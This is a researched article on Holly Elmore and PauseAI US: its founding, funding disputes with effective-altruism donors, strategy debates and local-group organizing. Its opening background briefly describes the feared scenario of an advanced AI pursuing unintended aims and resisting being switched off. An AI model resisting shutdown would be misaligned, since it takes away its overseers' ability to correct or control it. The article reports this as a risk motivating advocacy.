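# Holly Elmore's grassroots model and the local groups of PauseAI US

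## What is PauseAI US and how did Holly Elmore come to found it?

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that organizes volunteers to demand a halt to the development of frontier AI until it is safe to proceed. "Frontier AI" means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the training of more capable ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded PauseAI US and is its executive director.

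The fear behind the demand starts with how developers make these systems. They train a system on very large amounts of data and reward it for good results, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what aims it has acquired. Some researchers argue that a system much better than people at planning, programming and persuasion could pursue aims its makers never intended, resist being switched off, and leave humanity dead or powerless. Others think this is unlikely or far off. Elmore has said that her forecast is less gloomy than some of her supporters', and that she would consider AI the most important issue in the world even if the chance of extinction were lower.

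In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. The companies did not pause. PauseAI US asks for considerably more, using "Pause" to mean a global, indefinite halt established by an international treaty. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, Elmore describes a halt that lasts until there is "representative oversight" and development can continue safely.

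The organization expects to be useful even if it doesn't win that treaty. On its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, it predicts that most of its good effects will come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss, which would make milder safety laws easier to pass. The page lists three kinds of work: media appearances, volunteer-led local groups, and grassroots lobbying, in which constituents rather than paid lobbyists ask their own representatives for a policy. Supporters don't have to share the fear of extinction. Elmore says they include artists worried about copyright, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists.

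### From evolutionary biology to protest

Elmore earned a doctorate in organismic and evolutionary biology at Harvard. She also led the student group for effective altruism (EA) there, according to PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024). EA is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it has funded and staffed much of the work on AI safety. Elmore organized for it at Harvard from 2014 to 2020, then joined Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the movement, where she studied whether people could improve the lives of wild animals.

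The open letter led Elmore to public protest, an approach that she told the Future of Life Institute "wasn't being tried" and that she could take on herself. She began organizing protests independently in 2023. By her account, this forced her out of her job at Rethink Priorities. For a time no organization paid her, and she later recorded her salary for those months as a debt that PauseAI US owed her.

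Some accounts date the founding of PauseAI US to 2023, when Elmore was organizing the campaign, and others to 2024, when it became a corporation. An earlier version of PauseAI's *Legal information* gives 24 January 2024 as the day PauseAI US registered in California as a public benefit nonprofit corporation.

Two early participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, favored illegal civil disobedience, which Elmore rejected. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The two men launched a separate group, Stop AI, in 2024. Stop AI says it removed both in 2025.

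### Relation to PauseAI Global

PauseAI US is more easily confused with PauseAI Global, the international organization. Joep Meindertsma, who runs a Dutch software company, started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman reports that he took the name from the Future of Life Institute's letter. PauseAI Global's legal body is a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI. The 2026 version of PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the foundation to 13 February 2024, about three weeks after the California registration, and lists a board of three unpaid members with Meindertsma as chairman. Maxime Fournes is its chief executive. PauseAI US has its own executive director, staff, budget and American tax status.

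In practice, PauseAI US and the global PauseAI overlapped at first. A 2024 PauseAI team list shows Elmore as leader of the international protest team and Felix De Simone, her organizing director, as leader of both the lobbying team and the team that managed all the others. In September 2024, PauseAI US planned to send books and letters to American politicians. According to the planning document, Meindertsma had "executive oversight" of the project and Elmore was its sponsor. A later PauseAI page describes PauseAI US as one of the national organizations in a network that the global body coordinates.

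Da Rui and Fournes, both on the global organization's staff, told prospective donors in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026) that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Dave Kasten, who objects to what he calls Elmore's personal attacks on him, replied that their history was incomplete because it left out how closely the two organizations had developed together. Another reader thought that without a change of name, the public would credit or blame each organization for the other's conduct despite any disclaimer. Da Rui answered that the shared history was not central to an already long post and promised to say more about it. The team list and the planning document show that Kasten is right about the early overlap, but PauseAI US has been a separate corporation since January 2024.

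The distinction mattered in April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Both organizations condemned the attack, and Elmore told Goldman that the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organizing.

### Staff and finances

Elmore has run PauseAI US with a staff of three, both in November 2024 and at the end of 2025. De Simone had organized an EA group at the University of Chicago and worked on environmental campaigns in several states. In Massachusetts and California, he met with about 60 state legislative offices to support clean energy and pollinator bills, and both bills passed. He moved to Washington in August 2024 to lobby Congress and connect constituents with their representatives. Lee Green, the director of operations, had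 more than twenty years of experience in strategy consulting and process engineering. Green's first tasks were legal compliance and a website to handle events and volunteer training, so that Elmore could focus on strategy and fundraising instead of administration.

Green had only just arrived when the money ran short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn largely finances, had given PauseAI US several early "speculation grants". In its main round of 2024 it gave nothing. Elmore, who had expected more, announced in November that the organization had full funding only until the end of the year, and she asked for $150,000 to keep it going until the middle of 2025. Her figures show how little besides people the organization pays for:

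| Yearly cost, as Elmore estimated it in November 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $260,000 |
| Operating costs, such as bookkeeping, software and insurance | about $24,000 |
| Specific events | $7,500 to $15,000 |

Salaries took almost 90% of the budget. Elmore had gone without some of her pay when the organization could not afford it, and donated part of the rest back. She wrote that in the worst case, PauseAI US could shrink to just her, on a salary she could live on in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most of the work of setting it up would not be lost.

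That did not happen. One supporter gave $90,000 through Manifund, an online charitable funding platform. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile that draws on tax filings, records a 2024 grant of $100,000 from Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund, for the period "2025 through Q2". The $100,000 probably includes the $90,000 gift, and it is two-thirds of what Elmore had asked for. For 2024, the year of the crisis, Lucidodata's *PAUSEAI US* reports revenue of $288,000 and expenses of $249,000.

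Manifund was also the organization's fiscal sponsor at the time. It received tax-deductible donations on behalf of PauseAI US and kept 5% while the organization's own application for 501(c)(3) charitable status was pending. PauseAI US now has that status, which limits how much it can spend on lobbying. Elmore put the limit at roughly 20% of spending under the rule the organization had chosen, so she also applied to set up a 501(c)(4) companion organization, the PauseAI US Action Fund, which would let her raise money for lobbying without that cap.

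### The dispute with EA funders

The EA movement spends heavily on AI safety but gave little to Elmore, one of its own former organizers. She thinks this is because its leading figures are too close to the AI companies. In the discussion of the 2024 appeal, she pointed out that Tallinn had invested in AI companies, and suggested that the people who choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund might be "more biased in favor of industry than they realize". She called for EA to divest. A year later, she wrote to the EA community about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest funder, which had turned down the idea of Pause advocacy in 2023. She called its reasons nonsensical and said she now believed it had lied to her to serve Anthropic's interests. She also accused EAs of staying away from her protests and then citing the small turnout as a reason to dismiss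 the whole strategy.

Readers disputed this. In the 2024 discussion, one said that Tallinn's reasons for leaving grant decisions to others mostly had nothing to do with his investments, and that he generally did not vote on the fund's grants at all. Under the later message, another argued that people could honestly disagree about how the public would receive a Pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Someone in the same exchange asked what PauseAI US had achieved, in figures, and at what cost. One reader noted that a refusal may mean only that an application fell just below a funder's threshold. He added that PauseAI US had ranked high in the community's 2024 vote on where to donate, though not quite high enough to receive money, and that many of Elmore's posts had been popular. Elmore replied that the hostility came from the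 professional core in the Bay Area, not the wider membership.

Elmore's explanation does not fit the Survival and Flourishing Fund well. The fund made the speculation grants despite Tallinn's investments, and Elmore later named it among her funders, along with the Future of Life Institute. When she published the 2024 appeal, the fund had not yet told her why it refused. There is less evidence about Open Philanthropy. Elmore reported a private exchange and how she interpreted the motive behind it, but she offered no evidence that would let an outsider tell whether the motive was a conflict of interest or an ordinary judgment that protests were a poor use of money.

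### The budget for 2026

In her message of late 2025, Elmore said that continuing at the same level would cost $440,000 in 2026. She hoped to raise $1 million, enough to build a reserve and hire beyond the staff of three. By comparison, PauseAI Global says it had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries.

It is unclear whether she reached the $1 million, since the tax return for 2026 is not due until 2027. PauseAI US does show signs of growth. It counts more than 50 local groups, and by 2026 it had an employee whom Kasten identified as its development director, a fundraising post. But in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a survey of grassroots AI safety organizations published on 25 November, Gates (2026) judged them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and wanted new money to reach them within weeks. Gates is a former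 full-time grassroots advocate and is evidently sympathetic to the work.

Elmore's public manner divides potential donors close to EA. In the 2026 discussion of PauseAI Global's appeal, Kasten said he would never give PauseAI US a dollar while she was associated with it, citing her attacks on him and others on social media. He had, however, told people with different priorities that a donation made sense. The employee defended her practice of telling people that it is wrong to work for AI companies. Another participant read her posts, found much in them appealing, and began to consider donating.

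PauseAI US's public fundraising campaigns still involve small sums. In October 2026 it was asking for $10,000 to license software for tracking calls to lawmakers, which its staff then tracked with an online form. Nine supporters had given $6,375 in total.

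## Why does Elmore want ordinary citizens, and not only experts, to press for AI safety?

Elmore made her case for public campaigning in a 2023 essay for AI Pause Debate Week, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of her readers already feared advanced AI, but many doubted that protests and petitions could do anything about it. She told them they were using only half of the available methods.

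### Inside game and outside game

Elmore used the term "inside game" for the familiar approach of working within an institution to change it. In AI safety this meant taking jobs at AI companies, doing technical research, or quietly seeking influence in government. The "outside game" puts pressure on the same institutions through protests, press coverage and voters. She thought AI safety had neglected the outside game partly because people in the field were technical, and partly because most of the public dismissed the danger as science fiction until ChatGPT appeared. By 2023 the public was ready to listen, but hardly anyone was talking to them about the danger.

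Elmore thinks the inside game also had drawbacks. People who depend on AI companies for a salary, or for access to their models, may come to share the companies' idea of how much risk is acceptable. The approach confuses outsiders too, because most people don't expect someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone to help build it. They may suspect that person of being insincere or of trying to write rules that suit the industry.

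Elmore's main comparison came from animal advocacy, where she had worked before. The Humane League campaigns for food companies to adopt better welfare standards. Direct Action Everywhere is more radical, and its activists might break into a factory farm at night, take some of the animals and film the conditions. A company is more likely to sign a welfare commitment when refusing would leave it worse off. Several people had told Elmore that they wanted "a Humane League for AI" instead of her protests. She replied that the Humane League also holds protests and benefits from having more radical groups around it.

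The comparison suits modest reforms better than a Pause. A food company can treat its animals better and stay in business, but a Pause would stop an AI company from developing its next flagship product. The comparison helps to explain the smaller gains Elmore hoped for, such as companies trying to repair their reputations by inviting in outside testers. Since PauseAI US forbids lawbreaking, it resembles the Humane League more than Direct Action Everywhere.

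In 2023 Elmore mostly attributed the neglect of the outside game to history and habit, but in June 2025 she blamed vanity. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts on the same forum, she wrote that EAs saw themselves as a technocratic elite, "not as humble grassroots organizers", and were disappointed to find that they had a chance to rally the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed that courage was lacking. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and that he had struggled with the pressure himself. Esben Kran, a technical researcher, said the policy professionals he met were afraid to mention extinction or a pause at all.

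Another participant, Denkenberger, thought Elmore was blaming a whole community for an accelerationist minority. He guessed that most EAs opposed a pause but also disliked the companies' racing. Elmore answered that she meant the influential people in the Bay Area and Washington. Kokotajlo and Kran lend some support to her point about fear. Neither shows that people reject a pause to protect their status, and several opponents of a pause have given detailed reasons.

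### What citizens are supposed to add

Elmore's essay argues that pressure from constituents would help politicians who want to regulate AI resist a rich industry lobby. It would also help safety advocates who work with AI companies. The Alignment Research Center, which tested companies' models for dangerous abilities, had to worry about losing access to them. With enough public suspicion, Elmore wrote, companies might beg for its evaluations. She also thought slow government could be useful. Environmental assessments for American construction projects take a federal agency 3.4 years on average, and a delay that long would be welcome if dangerous AI might be only five years away.

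Citizens can press for a law without knowing how to write it. Elmore answered critics who found the demand for a Pause too vague by distinguishing a law's letter, the exact mechanism, from its spirit, the purpose it should achieve. She argued that specialists and legislators work out the letter, while advocates show that the public wants the purpose.

The need to reach ordinary citizens also explains the slogan "Pause AI". To understand "Align AI", the public would have to know that alignment means making a system pursue the aims its makers intend, and people who misunderstood it could end up supporting work that makes AI more powerful. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. Elmore thought "Pause AI" was short, clear and hard to misread in a harmful way. A pause would also shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a system is dangerous, to companies, which would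 have to show that it was safe to build.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was less comfortable with slogans. In 2023, jacobjacob, a user of the forum LessWrong, brought him and Elmore together for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had gone to a protest with a sign that read "Careful Now" because he couldn't think of much else short enough that he fully endorsed. He said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that listeners take away a more general message, that AI is dangerous and there is a solution that doesn't involve building it. By the end, Miles accepted that pausing was better than not pausing, but he still wasn't sure that campaigning for a pause would improve the world. One of Elmore's co-organizers, by contrast, was surer of the campaign than of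 the policy.

The slogan "Pause AI" is less clear about how much AI should stop. Elmore's essay defines a Pause as a halt to developing frontier models. When the dialogue turned to whether the slogan might hold up useful, narrow systems, she said she meant pausing both development and deployment. People are unlikely to hear the slogan as a call to build more AI, but they could easily disagree about which systems it covers.

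### One demand, many grievances

Elmore argued that a Pause would address all the harms of AI at once, or at least keep existing harms from getting worse. Someone who fears extinction can therefore march beside a worker who fears automation, an illustrator whose pictures a company used without permission, or a woman whose face appears in a deepfake. De Simone similarly described PauseAI US in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, as a big tent for anyone who agrees with the group's solutions, no matter why they are concerned.

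A halt to training new frontier models would not pay the illustrator or take existing deepfake software off the internet. It would give these people a common opponent and some protection against worse harms, but they would still need other laws to address the harms that led them to join.

Miles had a different worry, that opponents of a campaign with three arguments could answer the weakest and appear to have won. He was broadly optimistic about technology but thought advanced AI was a special case because it might get what it wants instead of what people want. He felt that complaints that apply equally to the internet blurred that distinction. He would have liked separate groups, including one of proud Luddites whom he could argue with. Elmore accepted that the extra arguments might weaken a debater's case but doubted that they made the public less willing to act.

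Polling suggests that Elmore needs to campaign on people's other grievances about AI as well as extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, cites a 2025 Seismic survey in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

### What the polls show

Polls were among Elmore's main reasons for optimism in 2023. Her essay cited surveys by YouGov, the AI Policy Institute and her former employer, Rethink Priorities. The EA Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a 2025 Gallup poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the most recent poll, by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organization.

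| Poll of Americans | Result |
|---|---|
| YouGov, the week after the open letter of March 2023 | 58% to 61% supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording |
| Rethink Priorities, repeating that poll | 51% supported it |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, August 2023 | 76% worried about extinction from machine intelligence; 82% wanted to go slowly |
| Poll of 21 to 27 August 2023 | 58% supported a six-month pause |
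| Gallup, October 2025 | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even at the cost of speed |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast; 8% thought it too slow |

These questions differ too much to show a trend, and none of them describes what PauseAI US wants, an indefinite halt under an international treaty. The drop from about 60% to 51% when Rethink Priorities repeated the YouGov poll shows the risk of relying on any single number. Still, a majority in every survey favored caution. In AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points, that majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

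Opinions this widespread may still have little effect on a politician who expects nobody to base their vote on them. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. A voter who sees no difference between the parties has no obvious way to reward either. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet he continued to oppose a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who was interviewed, expected self-driving trucks to take his job and said he could do nothing about it.

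Congress has responded to broad opposition at least once, in 2025, when 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, credits genuine popular opposition, which the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn used to press their colleagues. He says PauseAI played a very small part by comparison. So unorganized opinion can matter when prominent people take it up, at least when the aim is to block a bill. Winning a treaty would require politicians to spend years on something difficult. Elmore's case for organizing is stronger there, because a constituent who keeps calling shows a commitment that polls don't measure.

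### Could campaigning backfire?

In her essay, Elmore called polarization the biggest danger of public advocacy. She imagined Trump adopting the words "Pause AI" and his opponents embracing fast AI development in response. To counter this, she proposed a diverse coalition that would be hard to identify with one party. She added that AI would become politicized whether or not her readers took part.

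A commenter on the essay thought this argument was too hasty. He wrote that politicization comes in degrees and that some kinds leave more room for sane discussion than others. He saw valuable progress in 2023, including bipartisan interest in Congress, and asked whether Microsoft executives would have signed a public statement on AI risk if protests had begun six months earlier. De Simone told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in America and that AI must avoid the same fate "at all costs". In the 2026 poll, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast, but voters in both parties still lean the same way. Trump has come out against slowing down, the reverse of what Elmore imagined.

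Another commenter, David, objected to hostility rather than publicity. He argued that confrontation makes people tense and less interested in the truth, and that a movement can turn from polite to hostile more easily than it can turn back. He guessed that Martin Luther King had done more good than Malcolm X, and that the animal charity Mercy for Animals had done more than the confrontational PETA. He also cited a 2018 paper by Simpson and colleagues, which found that violent protest reduces support for a movement because it makes the protesters look unreasonable.

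Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they kept working, but she would not rule out nonviolent hostility forever. She replied that people think they hate PETA while moving toward its views and forgetting they ever disagreed. Neither she nor David had evidence that could settle the matter. The 2018 paper concerns violence, which Elmore rejects outright, and David suggested only that angry but peaceful campaigning could plausibly have the same effect.

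This exchange concerns the radical flank effect, the influence that a movement's more radical groups have on support for its moderate ones. Elmore relies on the helpful version, in which a demand for a Pause makes licensing or compulsory testing look modest. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, told Transformer that radicals can help a whole movement by drawing attention to its issue, or taint it through violence. Her example of the helpful version was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the blockades and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy.

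This evidence only partly supports Elmore. Insulate Britain combined a fairly ordinary demand with disruptive tactics, whereas PauseAI US combines a very large demand with lawful ones. Its protests are also small, so they may not attract the attention that made the British protests work. Leicht, drawing on research on environmental protest, adds that moderates benefit only when the public can clearly tell them apart from the radicals. He thinks such a clear distinction is very unlikely when safety advocates deliberately build the movement themselves, and he expects shared funding to tie the movement to the field's policy organizations.

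### Now or later?

Some people who take the danger seriously want to save the demand for a pause until it can do more good. In the discussion of Elmore's 2025 posts, Denkenberger quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation of why he had not signed the open letter of 2023. Shulman said that a pause would have far more impact later, and that an early one, particularly a voluntary one, might use up the opportunity. An early pause would also require a great deal of political capital for a small benefit, he said. He preferred doing more alignment research and giving governments the power to supervise companies and limit the worst corner-cutting.

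Denkenberger quoted these remarks in reply to Elmore, who had told him that Shulman had recently clarified in a message to her that he opposed unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate. Denkenberger accepted part of her point, since Shulman had called a binding agreement among the great powers "much more suitable". But Shulman also ranked an early pause below other requests to policymakers because of its political drawbacks, an objection that applies to joint pauses as well as unilateral ones. His remarks date from around the end of 2023, and AI has advanced so far since then that they are poor evidence of what he would advise now.

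Elmore had answered the general argument in her essay. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous threshold lies, she wrote, and a pause just short of it would leave no room for error. Because winning support takes an unknown amount of time, campaigners can't plan to succeed at the last safe moment. Society may also grow so attached to advanced AI that it refuses to stop. She expects a campaign to create political capital, which Shulman treats as something a campaign uses up.

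She conceded that pausing carries one serious risk. If governments restrict the computing power used for training while researchers keep improving their methods, the first large training run after the restriction ends could produce a sudden and unpredictable jump in ability. She suggested tighter control of chip production or scheduled increases in the permitted computing power, and concluded that the extra time for research was worth the risk.

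### Leicht's case against a movement

The most thorough criticism of movement-building is Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He argues that useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, while mass movements keep the same demands and treat a change of course as betrayal. Supporters also cannot tell whether they are winning, he adds. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but the risk of extinction has no comparable measure. Without one, a movement may drift toward more popular causes, such as general hostility to technology companies.

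PauseAI US has a partial defense, because its demand is about as simple as Britain's departure from the European Union, which Leicht offers as a model of success. "Until it is safe" also includes no computing threshold that could go out of date. But this vagueness also makes the slogan harder to use. Leicht warns that a politician can satisfy people who "want AI regulation" with a law that does little for safety. Elmore's division between the spirit of a law and its letter depends on specialists being able to hold legislators to the spirit, and on citizens noticing if they fail.

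Leicht also fears that organized campaigns could undermine the support that already exists. Politicians take unprompted calls from voters as a sign of a much larger mood, but they may discount all the calls once they learn that funded organizations arranged some of them. PauseAI US is somewhat open to this charge, since its small paid staff organizes volunteers and its funders include major donors to AI safety. Elmore resents the coolness of EA's largest funder, but it at least makes it harder to portray her volunteers as that funder's creation.

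John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, told Leicht that he was shocked by the idea that a small group in San Francisco should decide who talks about a danger to everyone's children. Leicht answered that he welcomed public engagement and objected only to building it strategically. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Sherman's own career gives Leicht some support. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language.

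### The search for a broader base in 2026

In the spring of 2026, after the attack on Altman's home, Transformer argued that safety advocates had frightened people without giving them enough to do, and that political organizing offers angry people a better outlet than violence. Transformer pointed out that decades of dire warnings about the climate had not produced a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. It also described a March protest in San Francisco, called Stop the AI Race, where Elmore spoke. Between a few dozen and a couple hundred people came, mostly white men, some with signs that few passersby would have understood.

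Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would act on AI regardless and that organized constituencies would shape the result. He said AI safety could never match the industry's money without allies whose concerns are jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to explain AI risk, complained that people in the field won't try most things without concrete proof that they work. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the EA forum, proposes that advocates look for allies in unions, churches and town halls, with opposition to concentrated power as the common ground. One reader of the Transformer article warned that its strategies could make AI a left-wing cause, and added that the populist right had its own reasons to fear mass unemployment and extinction.

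Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, wrote in November that some people treat the public like a "wild and crazy god" that one could awaken, but that she thought involving the public was not very dangerous (Grace 2026, *Live disagreements with people around me*). She thought clumsy regulation would mostly slow AI down by accident, and that slowing it too much would do tiny harm compared with failing to stop something dangerous. She also saw little risk that humanity would stop and never start again. Her argument answers critics who fear excessive regulation, but it is less of an answer to Leicht, who also worries about laws that look strict and leave the danger in place, for example by keeping a powerful model from the public while its developer goes on using it internally.

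Elmore is no longer alone in organizing ordinary citizens around such a broad appeal. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. The organization has three rules: AI should help people and not replace them, companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and nobody should build AI that humans cannot control. It starts with job losses, scams and child safety before moving on to catastrophic risk. Its long-term aim, which is close to Elmore's, is an international agreement not to build superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

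The two groups differ more in their approach. Humans in Control is concentrating on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who have not yet settled their positions. This gives public support, even if shallow, a specific time and place to have an effect. The group acknowledges that in-person organizing may grow too slowly for 2028, and that people who care about present harms may not want to campaign about losing control of AI. Volunteers have come forward, but the group thinks it is too early to say whether they will stay and build teams that can run without close direction from staff.

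## How do local groups recruit, train and protest?

PauseAI US has too few paid staff to run its local groups, so each group depends on an unpaid leader. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, De Simone (April 2025) asked for volunteers who could give 5 to 10 hours a week to run public events, meet elected officials, get to know local activists and journalists, and join national campaigns. He wanted people who knew something about AI policy, and welcomed both students with a few months of campus organizing and advocates with decades of experience. *Volunteer Opportunity*, a separate PauseAI US advertisement for the job, allows for up to 15 hours a week and adds petitions and social media to the duties.

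PauseAI US says its national office trains these leaders to run events, collect signatures and set up meetings between constituents and lawmakers. In return, leaders report to the office regularly and fit their work into its campaigns. In 2025 the office offered students a summer internship with similar duties and regular skills workshops.

Someone who offers to lead a group may not get a quick answer. In *Best way to start a local group*, a LessWrong user said they had applied to PauseAI US more than a month earlier and heard nothing. The user had previously volunteered for PauseAI Global and hadn't realized that the two were separate. In the meantime, the user set up a local coffee meetup. People with no group nearby can still take part. In *Lack of local communities*, equal-aqua asked how, and another volunteer suggested handing out flyers, contacting representatives and, for Americans,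 joining the PauseAI US server on the chat platform Discord.

### How many groups are there?

The number of groups has risen quickly, although the published figures may not all refer to the same thing. *Volunteer Opportunity*, from around early 2025, mentions groups in 9 cities. *Local Group Leader*, a later notice on an EA website, gives 20. In April 2026 PauseAI US had about 30 groups and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. By May it was telling donors it had founded more than 50 groups in 25 states, and it repeated the figure in October.

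PauseAI US probably didn't start 20 groups in a month. The larger count may include every group it ever founded, even those that have stopped meeting, while the April count may include only active ones. PauseAI US has spread beyond the major cities, with organizers in Boise and Anchorage. But without figures for members or meetings, an outsider can't tell how many groups are busy.

### From first contacts to a first event

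PauseAI's guide to local organizing explains in detail how to build a group. It is on PauseAI Global's website and names no author, so it can't be credited to Elmore. It suits American groups, since its sample campaign targets members of Congress. It calls local organizing the "heart and soul" of the movement, the same phrase De Simone used in his call for leaders.

A new leader who follows the guide opens a group chat, finds a partner and writes a plan. The sample plan's one goal is to persuade a representative and two senators to support an international treaty that halts frontier AI development. It sets targets of 10 opinion pieces or letters in local newspapers, 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents, along with public events and meetings at the congressional offices. The plan assumes that officials respond when an issue is visible and the public presses them on it. A group could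 meet all of these targets without persuading any of the three officials.

The leader recruits friends, classmates and colleagues first. Every invitation should include something to do soon, such as a welcome meeting at the library the next evening. Then the leader hands out flyers and writes to environmental groups, unions and EA groups, whose members are already used to volunteering. The guide's sample letter to a climate group compares AI companies to fossil-fuel companies and mentions the energy that AI training uses. Its sample email to professors is much milder. It describes PauseAI as working against "dangerous and unethical misuses" of AI and doesn't mention a halt, except in the organization's name. Elmore, by contrast, wants advocates to state the demand plainly.

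If another organization invites the leader to speak, the guide offers a pitch in six parts:

1. **Introduction:** who the speaker is and why they decided to act.
2. **Problem:** the danger, put in terms that matter to the audience, such as automation for a union.
3. **Solution:** a global moratorium on frontier AI development.
4. **Strategy:** building public support and meeting elected officials.
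5. **Urgency:** human-level AI may be only a few years away, and stopping it will get harder as systems improve.
6. **Call to action:** something the audience can do immediately, such as coming to the next meeting.

Each newcomer has a one-on-one meeting with the leader, who asks why they joined and what they enjoy doing, suggests a role and agrees on a next step. One volunteer might write to newspapers and keep in touch with journalists, while another speaks to outside groups, plans events or organizes calls to Congress. The whole team meets for about an hour, between once a week and once a month, and everyone leaves with a task.

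The group's first public event might be a talk or a documentary screening. Afterward, the audience writes letters to Congress by hand, using stamps and envelopes from the group, and hears about the next meeting. According to the guide, "a surprising number of new members" give up if they can't find the group's table inside a building.

Some volunteers will lose interest, so the guide advises leaders to give people a say in the plans, match them with work they like, hold purely social events and keep recruiting all year. When meetings produce more talk than action, it recommends leaving more time for planning and checking on people between meetings. This is sensible advice for any volunteer group, but the guide gives no figures on how many groups have survived by following it.

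Local organizers also come up with their own methods. At PauseCon, the PauseAI US conference in Washington in April 2026, one organizer described talking to people waiting in line at a music festival, and others immediately started planning to copy the idea. Another had run a petition table with "AI" on the banner. Passersby asked whether the petition was for or against AI, and many signed as soon as they heard it was against. Groups can evidently find people who dislike AI easily, but signatures collected that fast are weaker evidence that people want a treaty.

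### Planning a protest

PauseAI's protest guide, also from the global organization, tells organizers to choose a place that fits the message, such as a company's headquarters, and to decide exactly what to ask for. It advises them to advertise online about two weeks ahead and again the day before. It also suggests handing out flyers a week before the protest, ideally at the same place and hour, because people who pass by every week may be free then. Journalists should get a press release 24 to 48 hours in advance.

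Much of the guide's advice is about pictures. Signs need large letters and few words, and organizers should avoid swearing because news outlets often won't publish it. Ideally, someone who isn't protesting takes the photographs and crops them closely to make the crowd look fuller. Such cropping is ordinary publicity, but it makes a group's own photographs poor evidence of turnout. After the protest, the group shares a short video and goes for drinks, which the guide recommends as a way to build community.

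*National Groups*, the global PauseAI organization's advice to organizers in each country, recommends workshops on protesting. At PauseCon, PauseAI US held a workshop on lobbying and prepared for its protest with an informal sign-making session. The protest guide's rules of conduct are simple enough to explain on the day: stay peaceful, be friendly, and don't direct anger at people nearby.

### Big asks and small asks

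Elmore gives a protest two demands. The "big ask" is always "Pause AI", and she expects most onlookers to learn only that part of the message. The "small ask" is a narrower demand tied to the news. It usually goes into the press release and gives journalists a reason to cover the event.

Elmore's first protest, in September 2023, brought 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company releasing its language models for anyone to download and modify. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled that she could barely handle the interest from journalists, many of whom seemed to have their own complaints about Meta. Her second protest, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven around the world before the British government's AI safety summit. It got less coverage than she expected. She thought people found a complaint against a company easier to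 understand than one about a meeting in another country, which was partly why she chose OpenAI as her next target.

Elmore originally planned a general protest at OpenAI for 12 February 2024. On 10 January, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later *TIME* reported that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client. Elmore based the small ask on this news, demanding that OpenAI end the relationship and accept no military clients.

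Elmore's press release wrongly stated that OpenAI had changed its charter, when it had changed its usage policy. The charter sets out the company's mission, while the usage policy contains rules for customers of its public services, so the error made the change sound much more serious than it was. Elmore had quoted the charter in an early draft and then started using the word for both documents, and her proofreaders missed the mistake. When she noticed, she spent hours tracking down copies to correct, added a note about the error and told the protesters in their group chat. She also decided that her first employee would check all future communications.

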